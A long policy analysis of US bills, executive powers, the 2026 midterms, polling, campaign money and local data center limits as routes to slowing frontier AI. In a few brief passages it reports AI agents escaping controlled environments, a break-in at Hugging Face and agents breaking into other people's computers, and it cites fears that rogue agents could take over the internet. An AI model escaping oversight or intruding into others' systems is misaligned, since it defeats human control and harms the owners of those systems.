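Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The bills that come closest to requiring a slowdown have sponsors from both parties, and most let an official decide whether to order a stop.

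The Frontier Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other members, is probably the most important bill. It followed Obernolte and Trahan's (2026) *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a long discussion draft released in June, whose first part dealt with governing frontier AI. Under the Frontier Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development of AI if the company's actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would also require audits and risk assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess the companies.

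Unlike most of the alternatives, that power would let the government pause development as well as release. But "imminent" would be a hard standard to meet, because the harm people fear from a training run may come months later, and a company would argue that a model still in training doesn't threaten anyone yet. If Congress wanted the government to be able to act earlier, it could replace "imminent" with a list of test results that would justify a suspension.

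The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain the ability to suspend or shut down their advanced systems. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of "catastrophic harm". This is an emergency measure for existing models, and it wouldn't necessarily prevent a developer from training another.

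In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill covers systems trained on more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the testing program, and companies could not deploy a covered system without taking part, though they could continue training one. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The bill also calls for options, including nationalization, if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

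*S. 2938* would fine violators at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter. A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million, less than half a percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it went public. Unless regulators set fines well above the minimum, a large company might choose to pay them and continue.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What the government could stop | What would trigger it |
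|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Independent and Democrat | Development of all advanced AI, then any unapproved model | Automatic when the bill became law |
| Frontier Act | Republican and Democrat | One company's development | Commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Democrat and Republican | Operation of a particular system | Homeland Security finds it capable of catastrophic harm |
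| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Republican and Democrat | Deployment | Failure to take part in federal testing |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Democrat and Republican | Nothing | None; it asks for technical guidelines on AI agents |

The bipartisan bills are easier to pass partly because they let the executive branch decide when to act. While Trump is president, his appointees would make those decisions. The Frontier Act could therefore become law in 2027 and produce no pause before 2029. It would still be useful because the power, auditors and staff would be ready if an incident changed the administration's mind or a different administration took office.

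Bipartisan sponsorship does not guarantee passage either. In December 2024 Republican Mitt Romney and several colleagues from both parties introduced a Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have put the office in the Commerce Department. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended about two weeks later. Pressure has grown since then. In September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

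### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has not written a bill. His November essay offers an "early outline" of five things a federal law should contain:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the dangers of training a model and using it internally, as well as those of releasing it.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block one that was unsafe.
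- **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to let them check whether safety measures worked as claimed.
- **A speed limit.** The 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successor would become law.
- **Pacing.** A company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safeguards had improved to match.

The outline goes further than the Hawley bill because it would let regulators block training, a power that InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) also reports. It goes further than the Frontier Act in one respect, because regulators wouldn't need to show that a catastrophe was imminent.

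The waiting period is the most original part. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, by Gupta, quotes Amodei comparing it to "a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. The comparison is fairly good, because the rule would restrict more as development sped up. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 180 days. With a 90-day wait, it can use its newest model for AI research half the time. If new models arrive every 120 days, that falls to a quarter, and if they arrive every 90 days, each model is out of date by the time the company may use it. The company could still use the previous generation during each wait.

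A law would have to define when a model is "much more capable" and when its training is finished. Developers update models continually, so a company could release ten small improvements and claim that none of them triggered the pause. Embedded evaluators could help judge such claims and decide which work counts as exempt safety research. This is a reason to pass the principles together.

The power to extend the waiting period may matter more than its initial length. The extension could be considerable, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Although Amodei explicitly rejects a pause, an agency that could turn 90 days into a year would have most of the power needed to pause AI-driven AI research, and whether it used that power would depend on who ran it.

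Some critics think this is far too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Casar responded within hours, writing "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" and pointing to his own bill. thezvi supports compulsory risk assessments but worries about who would judge them. He says that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and keeps another that actually guides its work. A federal law could easily produce the same result if it only required companies to file a document.

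Trump argued in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", so he seems unlikely to sign a law containing all five principles. The first three resemble steps in the White House accord he signed with the companies, so a law limited to those would build on something he has already accepted. But only the other two, the speed limit and the pacing rule, would slow AI development, and he has the most reason to reject them.

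### Trading state law for federal rules

The best thing Democrats have to offer Republicans and the industry may be preemption, a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject. Companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Trump also wants preemption. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding some federal money from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of both parties opposed the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states", and he was right on the central point. The president can send lawyers to argue that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but only Congress can pass a new statute to displace it.

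Congress has refused to block state AI laws without getting something in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act paired a temporary ban on certain state laws with a national plan, but it has not moved since the House sent it to a dozen committees.

A real trade would give companies a single national standard and give safety advocates federal rules with penalties. After the November elections, Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more state governments. Companies therefore have more reason to fear strict state laws and might accept stricter federal ones to avoid them. Democrats would also be giving up more than they would have a year ago if they let a national standard replace state laws.

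Amodei does not want a broad trade of this kind. He says a federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and that companies that comply with it should still face lawsuits for careless harm. thezvi agrees about frontier AI but is open to preempting state laws on ordinary matters such as labeling AI content, deepfakes and child safety. That narrower preemption looks like the most natural bargain, though child safety might be the hardest part to agree on, because even the White House promised to leave state child safety laws alone.

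Timing is the main risk for anyone who wants a slowdown. If Congress preempted state laws immediately but the federal rules took three years, nobody would regulate frontier AI in between. Congress could avoid this by displacing a state law only after the matching federal rule was in force, and by restoring the state law if the federal government stopped enforcing that rule. Without those conditions, Democrats could give up working laws in California and elsewhere in exchange for an agency that Trump had no interest in running.

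### What the president could do without Congress

A president who wanted a pause could act much faster than Congress, but no existing statute clearly lets him order companies to stop training AI. Several statutes come close enough to granting that power that his lawyers would try to use them.

Export control law is probably the best fit for imposing a pause. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a strict rule on frontier models could disrupt development as well as foreign sales. The department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without the usual rulemaking. But the law gives the government no general power over what Americans build for each other, so a company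 could keep training at home with American staff.

The Defense Production Act lets the president give defense orders priority and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. In 2023 Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the act's information-gathering powers to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations, but did not restrict them. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president could try to use the act to allocate computing power away from training, but Congress wrote it to get things produced, and courts might doubt that it also lets a president prevent production.

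If the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him restrict transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The act could cover dealings with foreign customers and investors, but it would be much harder to apply to an American company training a model in an American data center.

Courts have stopped presidents who exceeded such powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorized it. More recently the Court has required clear authorization from Congress before agencies decide questions of great economic importance, and a nationwide halt to frontier AI would surely be one. A narrow order against one demonstrably dangerous model would be more likely to survive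 a court challenge.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, ExecutiveGov reports. The process might give officials early warning about a dangerous model, but companies can legally decline to take part. An executive order could not create the Sanders–Casar penalties, since only Congress can define a new federal crime.

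The closest thing to a precedent is the federal intervention over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models in mid-2026. Katja Grace's readers noted of such controls, however, that limiting release doesn't stop training. A company's compliance is also weak evidence that the government had the authority, because a developer that wants good relations with Washington may obey an order it could have defeated in court.

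The administration has also put pressure on Anthropic for reasons unrelated to slowing AI. After a public dispute over how the military could use the company's models in classified work, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company challenged the label in court, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The government can do real damage to a developer by cutting it off from federal business. A president could threaten to do this to get a pause, though the threat would work best on companies that depend on government contracts.

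Even if Congress overrode a veto, it would still rely on the president to enforce the law. In 2024 large majorities in both parties voted to ban TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending the delay. He could do the same with an AI pause. Companies that ignored the pause would be taking a bigger risk than the app stores did, however, because their executives could face a 20-year prison term. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so they could still do so after a new president took office in 2029.

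## How do elections and public opinion change the prospects?

A bill can sit in committee for years and then pass within weeks when the politics around it change. The political scientist John Kingdon described how this happens in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He saw three streams that run mostly independently of each other:

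- **Problems.** Officials start to see something as a matter for government, often because of a crisis.
- **Policies.** Specialists write and revise proposals, usually long before anyone in power wants them.
- **Politics.** Elections, the national mood and organized interests change what officials are willing to do.

A policy window opens when the streams meet. Advocates then have a short time to attach their proposal to the problem that has public attention. The window may close because the crisis fades, sympathetic officials leave, nobody has a workable proposal, or officials feel they have already dealt with the problem.

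### Did 2026 open a window?

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called such crises focusing events, meaning sudden, uncommon and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at roughly the same time. Congress had argued about oil spills for more than a decade when the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant also drew enormous attention, but it mostly hardened existing positions. Opponents of nuclear power thought it proved them right, and supporters pointed out that the reactor building had contained most of the radiation.

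In its effect on public opinion, the break-in at Hugging Face looks more like Three Mile Island than the Exxon Valdez oil spill. People who already wanted a pause saw AI escaping human control, while others saw a security failure that engineers could fix. The break-in produced no television images like those of the spill's oil-covered birds, and the public heard about it from the companies, weeks after OpenAI's engineers first noticed strange traffic.

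By September two of Kingdon's streams were in place. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning about their own products, and Congress had several bills to choose from. But the election was weeks away, and neither the Republican majority nor the president wanted to slow AI down. On September 28, as the Senate began its last week before the midterms, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only plausible action was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. The next day Trump and the companies signed their voluntary accord, which reassured people who wanted to think the problem was under control.

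Kingdon's account fits these events, but it would fit most others too. If Congress had passed a law in September, we could have said that the streams had met. The account is more useful as a checklist of what is missing, which in September was politics.

### What the election changed

By November 22, Democrats had won at least 258 House seats (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). Republicans held a 53–47 Senate majority before the election, but the last race, in Alaska, brought the Democrats to 56 seats (Hanson, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, 2026). Democrats also won seats in Texas, Kansas, South Carolina and Mississippi, where they rarely win statewide.

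National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) notes that the new majority will be able to investigate the administration and advance its own agenda, while Trump keeps his executive powers and his veto. For AI policy, the division looks roughly like this:

| | From January 3, 2027 | Until January 20, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Democrats decide which bills get hearings and votes | Trump can veto them |
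| Investigations | Democratic chairs can call hearings and issue subpoenas | Trump's Justice Department decides whether to prosecute people who defy them |
| Appointments | Senate Democrats can reject nominees | Trump chooses nominees and directs the agencies |
| Money | Democrats write the first drafts of spending bills | Trump has to sign them |

Subpoenas may work better against AI companies than against the administration. If an official refuses to hand over documents, Congress usually has to either rely on the Justice Department to prosecute or spend years in court. But a 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company. A developer could still argue that its training schedule is a trade secret, though that argument is weaker against Congress than against a competitor.

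The power to reject nominees also gives Democrats some leverage. For example, they could refuse to confirm a commerce secretary or another senior official until the administration agreed to test frontier models more thoroughly. Trump could respond by leaving an acting official in charge, as presidents of both parties have done. So this leverage might produce a few concessions on testing, but it is unlikely to produce a pause.

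### How politicians reacted

The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. She is a first-term Democrat from Arizona who sits on a House subcommittee for cybersecurity and information technology but has no leadership position, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Elon Musk replied that "It's a Brave New World". A man who said he had terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider, because AI research might save his life. Bostrom tries to quantify this objection.

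On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Hindustan Times reports that he again asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, the bill's House sponsor, wants the new majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

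The party's leaders were much less specific. On election night Hakeem Jeffries talked about extremism and corruption, and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised that "Relief is on the way". Neither mentioned AI in the remarks quoted by Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Their silence matters more than Ansari's enthusiasm because leaders decide which bills reach the floor.

A month later, Democrats still hadn't agreed on what to pass. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules among the leading ideas, but reports no consensus on which could get into a final law, whether federal rules should displace state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new AI committee. Most of these ideas would make frontier AI easier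 to supervise without directly slowing it.

Trump responded to the results by saying, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", though he added that he was open to good ideas. But Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology policy, told Miller and colleagues that the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" in places where the party needed it to. The Associated Press reports that some Republicans have also joined Democrats in proposing ways to slow AI. Losing an election may change some votes in Congress, but Trump cannot run for president again, so he has less reason to fear the voters.

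### The stock market fall

The Dow Jones index rose 3 percent on November 4, its best day after a midterm in 44 years (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). The next day the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent, erasing about $3 trillion in value. The Straits Times attributed the fall to fears of tougher AI regulation (*Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months*).

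Decent evidence supports that explanation. An index of chipmakers fell more than 12 percent, and several data center companies lost at least as much. Some AI-related stocks had already fallen during the previous day's rally, which makes the delay less puzzling. Gioino reports that on November 4, Vistra, which sells electricity, lost 14 percent and Vertiv, which supplies data centers, lost 13 percent.

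But at the same time, two officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, hinted at higher interest rates, and the chipmaker Qualcomm published disappointing results. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) also mentions worries that AI companies were taking on debt faster than they could earn it back. Nobody can say how much of the fall each of these caused. By the next morning, Nasdaq futures were up 1.7 percent.

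Even if AI policy was the main cause, investors seem to have worried about limits on building data centers, mostly at the state level. Alphabet and Amazon, which train frontier models and pay for data centers, each lost only 2.2 percent, about half as much as the S&P 500. Such small losses would be odd if investors expected Congress to stop these companies from training models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a pause would also save the companies a lot of money.

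The November 5 fall may still have political consequences. Trump sees AI as driving the stock market, and opponents of a slowdown can now cite the fall as a preview of what a slowdown would cost.

### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but pollsters have asked about this in very different ways. The table below includes older polls because their questions were more directly about a pause or a ban.

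| Poll | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | About 2,400 US adults | A pause on AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Whether to slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% say not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
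| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Not given in the Associated Press report | The pace of AI development | 64% say "too fast" |

In 2023, support for slowing AI development was about 20 percentage points higher than support for a pause. Question wording may explain part of that gap, since YouGov found about 60 percent support for a pause in April of that year. The figures might be higher today, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's computers.

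The 64 percent in the 2025 result includes both people who want to wait for proof of safety and people who never want superhuman AI at all. Only the second group clearly agrees with the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose, so the figure overstates clear support for it. The sponsors of three of these polls also have a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute campaign for stricter AI policy, and Rethink Priorities does research for people who worry about AI risk.

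A person can also agree that AI is moving too fast without caring enough to vote on it. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll reported in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.
- 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to exit polling cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.
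- The cost of living and government corruption were among voters' top concerns in an AP poll, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). In the same poll, 70 percent wanted Congress to act as a check on the Trump administration.

The 56 percent figure is less remarkable than it sounds for an issue that barely featured in earlier elections. The question combined AI with data centers, and someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may have no opinion about training runs. Voters could also choose as many major factors as they liked, and the number is almost always much lower when people must name a single top issue.

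The polls that politicians and journalists cite often measure concern about AI or support for regulation, not support for a pause or slowdown. NDTV reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84 percent saw AI as a threat to American workers and 73 percent thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm. Sanders told the Senate that 81 percent believe Congress isn't doing enough to regulate AI. A law on layoffs, chatbots for children or electricity prices might satisfy many of these people without slowing frontier AI.

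### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their investors funded much of the campaign debate about AI through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks spent the most.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Well-known donors | Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm; Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
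| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winning candidates | At least 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit published the results while two of Leading the Future's races were undecided. CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026) later reported that Leading the Future's candidate had lost one of them, the Mississippi Senate race.

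Leading the Future's candidates won about 85 percent of the time and Public First's 59 percent. Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway, so the gap doesn't show that voters preferred light regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed election records and found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The choice of races probably also explains why most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported.

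The South Carolina race is the best example of a risky bet that failed. Leading the Future and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Miller and colleagues, although other counts are lower. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". But Graham might have lost even without AI money on either side. Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas and Texas that year, and an unpopular war in Iran and high prices hurt the party everywhere.

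The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district is more informative because both networks took it seriously. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost even though the network supporting him spent almost twice as much, yet many journalists described the result as a victory for the industry's money. It's one race, and Bores had other opponents and other problems, but the result should make both networks doubt how much their spending can influence elections.

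The money may have a larger effect on politicians who are never targeted. A member of Congress who sees $8 million spent against a state legislator may decide to leave AI alone. That threat has seemed weaker since November. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after employees at his company objected to the campaign against Bores. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks lawmakers now fear being on the wrong side of voters more than they fear pro-AI spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group and would like this to be true, but the networks' retreat from contested races is some evidence that he is right.

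Campaign spending also doesn't guarantee that a candidate will support the donors' policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

Public First helped elect two new House members who know how to write AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Each was behind one of the most far-reaching state laws on AI, though neither law imposes a pause. They could have more influence on the details of a federal bill than their two votes suggest, especially while their party has no agreed plan.

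### Irreplaceable and the nuclear freeze

In the week of November 30, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign with a budget of at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. The campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Phil Aroneanu, the group's executive director, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. He also thinks opposition to regulation will collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken.

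The nuclear freeze movement began with a short, simple proposal. In 1980 the defense researcher Randall Forsberg asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists took the idea to town meetings and local ballots before they took it to Washington. In June 1982 a freeze rally in New York drew up to a million people. That year freeze measures passed in nine of the ten states that voted on them, failing only in Arizona.

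Congress was harder to persuade. In 1982 Markey, the senator now promising subpoenas, sponsored the House version of the freeze resolution. Supporters of a freeze lost in the House by two votes that August. Democrats then gained 26 House seats in the midterms, and the House passed a freeze resolution the following May by 278 to 149. But amendments had weakened it so much that the freeze could lapse if talks on reducing weapons failed. Later that month the House voted to pay for the MX, a new nuclear missile. The Senate set the freeze aside that October by 58 votes to 40. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it.

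The nuclear freeze movement won most of its local votes and one large vote in the House, but it never got a freeze into law. Congress later passed narrower limits, restricting tests of anti-satellite weapons in 1985 and suspending nuclear tests in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Historians disagree about how much else the freeze movement achieved. Lawrence Wittner argues that public protest pushed Reagan toward arms control, which led to the 1987 treaty eliminating a class of missiles. Paul Lettow gives more credit to Reagan himself, who had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years, and others emphasize Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in the Soviet Union in 1985. The political scientist David Meyer is critical of what happened in Washington, where politicians adopted a milder version of the freeze and the movement lost much of its energy. The timing suggests that the protests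 had some influence on Reagan, who opened talks on long-range weapons in June 1982, when they were at their height. But the treaty came after the movement had faded, so protest can't be the whole explanation.

Irreplaceable could probably copy the freeze's early success. A House resolution asking for a pause would need only a simple majority, and because it would have no legal force, Trump couldn't veto it. The vote would put every House member on record before the 2028 election. A similar resolution in the Senate would need 60 votes if opponents tried to block it. The danger, as Meyer describes it, is that members could vote for a vague resolution, tell their voters they had acted, and then oppose a binding law.

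Support for the freeze also depended on the details. In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, 72 percent of Americans favored a freeze, but most opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger. Opponents of an AI pause will ask whether it would leave China stronger. Joynes's comment suggests that the China argument has lost some of its power, but the campaign in which it failed was largely about prices and data centers. The argument might work better against a bill that required American companies to stop while Chinese ones continued.

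Reagan could have halted American missile production on his own, because the government was the only customer. But frontier AI companies have millions of customers and their own money, so a president who came to support a pause would still face the legal problems described in the previous section.

### The window from 2027 to 2028

Congress does most of its difficult work before a presidential campaign takes over. The timetable below is an estimate based on how Congress usually works.

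| Period | What Congress will be doing | Prospects for frontier AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | Setting up committees and hiring staff | Hearings and the first subpoenas |
| April to July 2027 | Writing bills, including the annual defense bill | The best time to agree on a text |
| September to December 2027 | Finishing spending and defense bills | The best chance of passing something |
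| January to June 2028 | Presidential and congressional primaries | Small bipartisan measures, and votes meant for the campaign |
| July to early November 2028 | Mostly campaigning | Very little without an emergency |
| November 2028 to January 3, 2029 | A final session after the election | The last chance for bills from this Congress |

The main window therefore runs for about nine months, from April to December 2027. If Congress took as long to respond to Hugging Face as it did to the Exxon Valdez spill, a law would pass in December 2027, at the end of that window and after the six to twelve months in which Amodei feared that rogue AI agents could take over the internet.

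Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. A bill on those subjects might well pass, but none of them requires a slowdown. Nat Purser, whose organization wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress. Investor Ritesh Malik told NDTV that he expected more hearings and scrutiny, but that sweeping laws were unlikely before 2029. Both views could be right, because audits are a much smaller request than a pause.

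Both parties also have reasons not to make a deal. Democrats may prefer campaigning against an unpopular industry to passing a weak law that lets Trump claim credit. Progressives already want presidential candidates to take a position on banning superintelligence (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). On the other side, Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

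A new incident could change all of this quickly if a bill were ready. After the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress worked for months on stricter accounting rules that President George W. Bush and much of his party considered excessive. A Senate committee approved a strong version on June 18, 2002. A week later, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a larger fraud. The Senate passed the bill 97 to 0 within three weeks, and Bush signed the final law, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, on July 30.

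Enron's collapse alone wasn't enough to get the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed. The act passed quickly after the WorldCom scandal because a committee had already settled the text. Supporters of an AI slowdown have several bills that differ on what should trigger a stop and who should order it. They could use 2027 to agree on one bill and get it through committee, even if Trump says he would veto it. If they don't, Congress may still be arguing about definitions when the next serious incident happens.

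## Would limits on data centers slow frontier AI?

Opponents of data centers, the buildings that house AI companies' chips, can win local limits without Congress. In November 2026, voters in dozens of communities approved such limits, while the bills that would pause frontier AI were still in committee. Local limits will probably do little to slow AI before 2029, because a data center that a town refuses today would not have opened for a year or two anyway, and the company can often build somewhere else. A national halt to construction could slow it much more.

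### Why this route wins votes

People who live near a proposed data center can picture the noise and lost farmland much more easily than they can picture a training run, and they already get a monthly electricity bill. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centers "almost every time" he knocked on doors. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) describes similar worries about bills, along with complaints about water use and officials who kept projects quiet.

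Local governments can already decide how land is used, and many let residents put a question on the ballot. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, opponents needed only 212 valid signatures to get a vote on banning data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of 20,000 American homes. They got 229, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, and more than three-quarters of voters approved the ban.

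Limits on data centers divide the parties less than most issues do. *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* (Clark, 2026) reports that a Republican and a left-leaning independent founded Conserve Ohio, which helped put bans on the ballot in ten towns. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) notes that deeply Republican Edgewater, Florida, and solidly Democratic Alhambra, California, both voted to prohibit data centers.

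Local limits on data centers do well on the four tests of feasibility. Towns usually have the authority to impose them, there are enough votes to pass them, and a data center under construction is hard to hide. Some limits should also last. Monterey Park, California, banned data centers in June, and Governing reports that only another public vote can reverse the ban. It is harder to tell whether these limits slow AI.

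### How many measures passed

Published counts of the ballot measures conflict because they cover different periods and some stopped before the votes were in.

The lowest figure, 33 out of 45, comes from a website called Data Centers on the Ballot. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, as of early November 4 restrictions had passed in 33 cases, were ahead in six and had lost in one, and five places had posted no results. The count was not final, so the figure doesn't mean that 12 measures failed.

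Sanders's figure, 46 out of 47 communities, matches a tally by the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports that the tally covers the whole year up to November 4. The complete count for November 3 alone is 40 out of 41, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Voters also favored limits in all six local measures decided earlier in the year, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). Adding those six gives 46 out of 47.

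| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Centers on the Ballot | November 3 measures, with counting unfinished | 33 of 45 restrictions passed, 6 leading |
| National Law Review | November 3 measures, fully counted | 40 of 41 for limits |
| Ballotpedia | All measures decided in 2026 by November 4 | 46 of 47 for limits |
| Redbud Consulting | November 3 measures, on its own list | 43 of 44 for limits |
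| Ohio Capital Journal | Measures nationwide, with two results pending | 44 of 47 for limits |

Some places voted on several measures, so the 47 are results rather than communities. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four zoning changes that would have allowed data centers, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Those rejections count as four results in favor of limits, although they added no new restriction.

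The measures also vary in strength. Some ban all data centers, but many apply only above 25 megawatts or pause approvals for as little as 180 days. Others require a public vote on large projects, and the one in Monroeville, Ohio, wasn't binding. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large industrial projects. Harwood has about 800 people and already had a data center project in progress.

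About 266,000 people voted on the local limits, and 77 percent favored them, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*. These voters were a tiny part of the national electorate, and they lived in places where the issue was already prominent enough to reach the ballot.

### Moratoriums in Washington and Texas

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop new data center construction across the country until legislation protected the public from the dangers of AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced their plan in March 2026. NDTV reports that Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill in June and that it went to committee.

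This condition connects construction to AI safety, unlike the local measures. Its effect would depend on which dangers the legislation had to cover. If protection from job losses and higher electricity bills were enough, Congress could lift the moratorium without addressing frontier models. The condition would also give technology companies a reason to support some kind of AI law, since they couldn't build until one passed.

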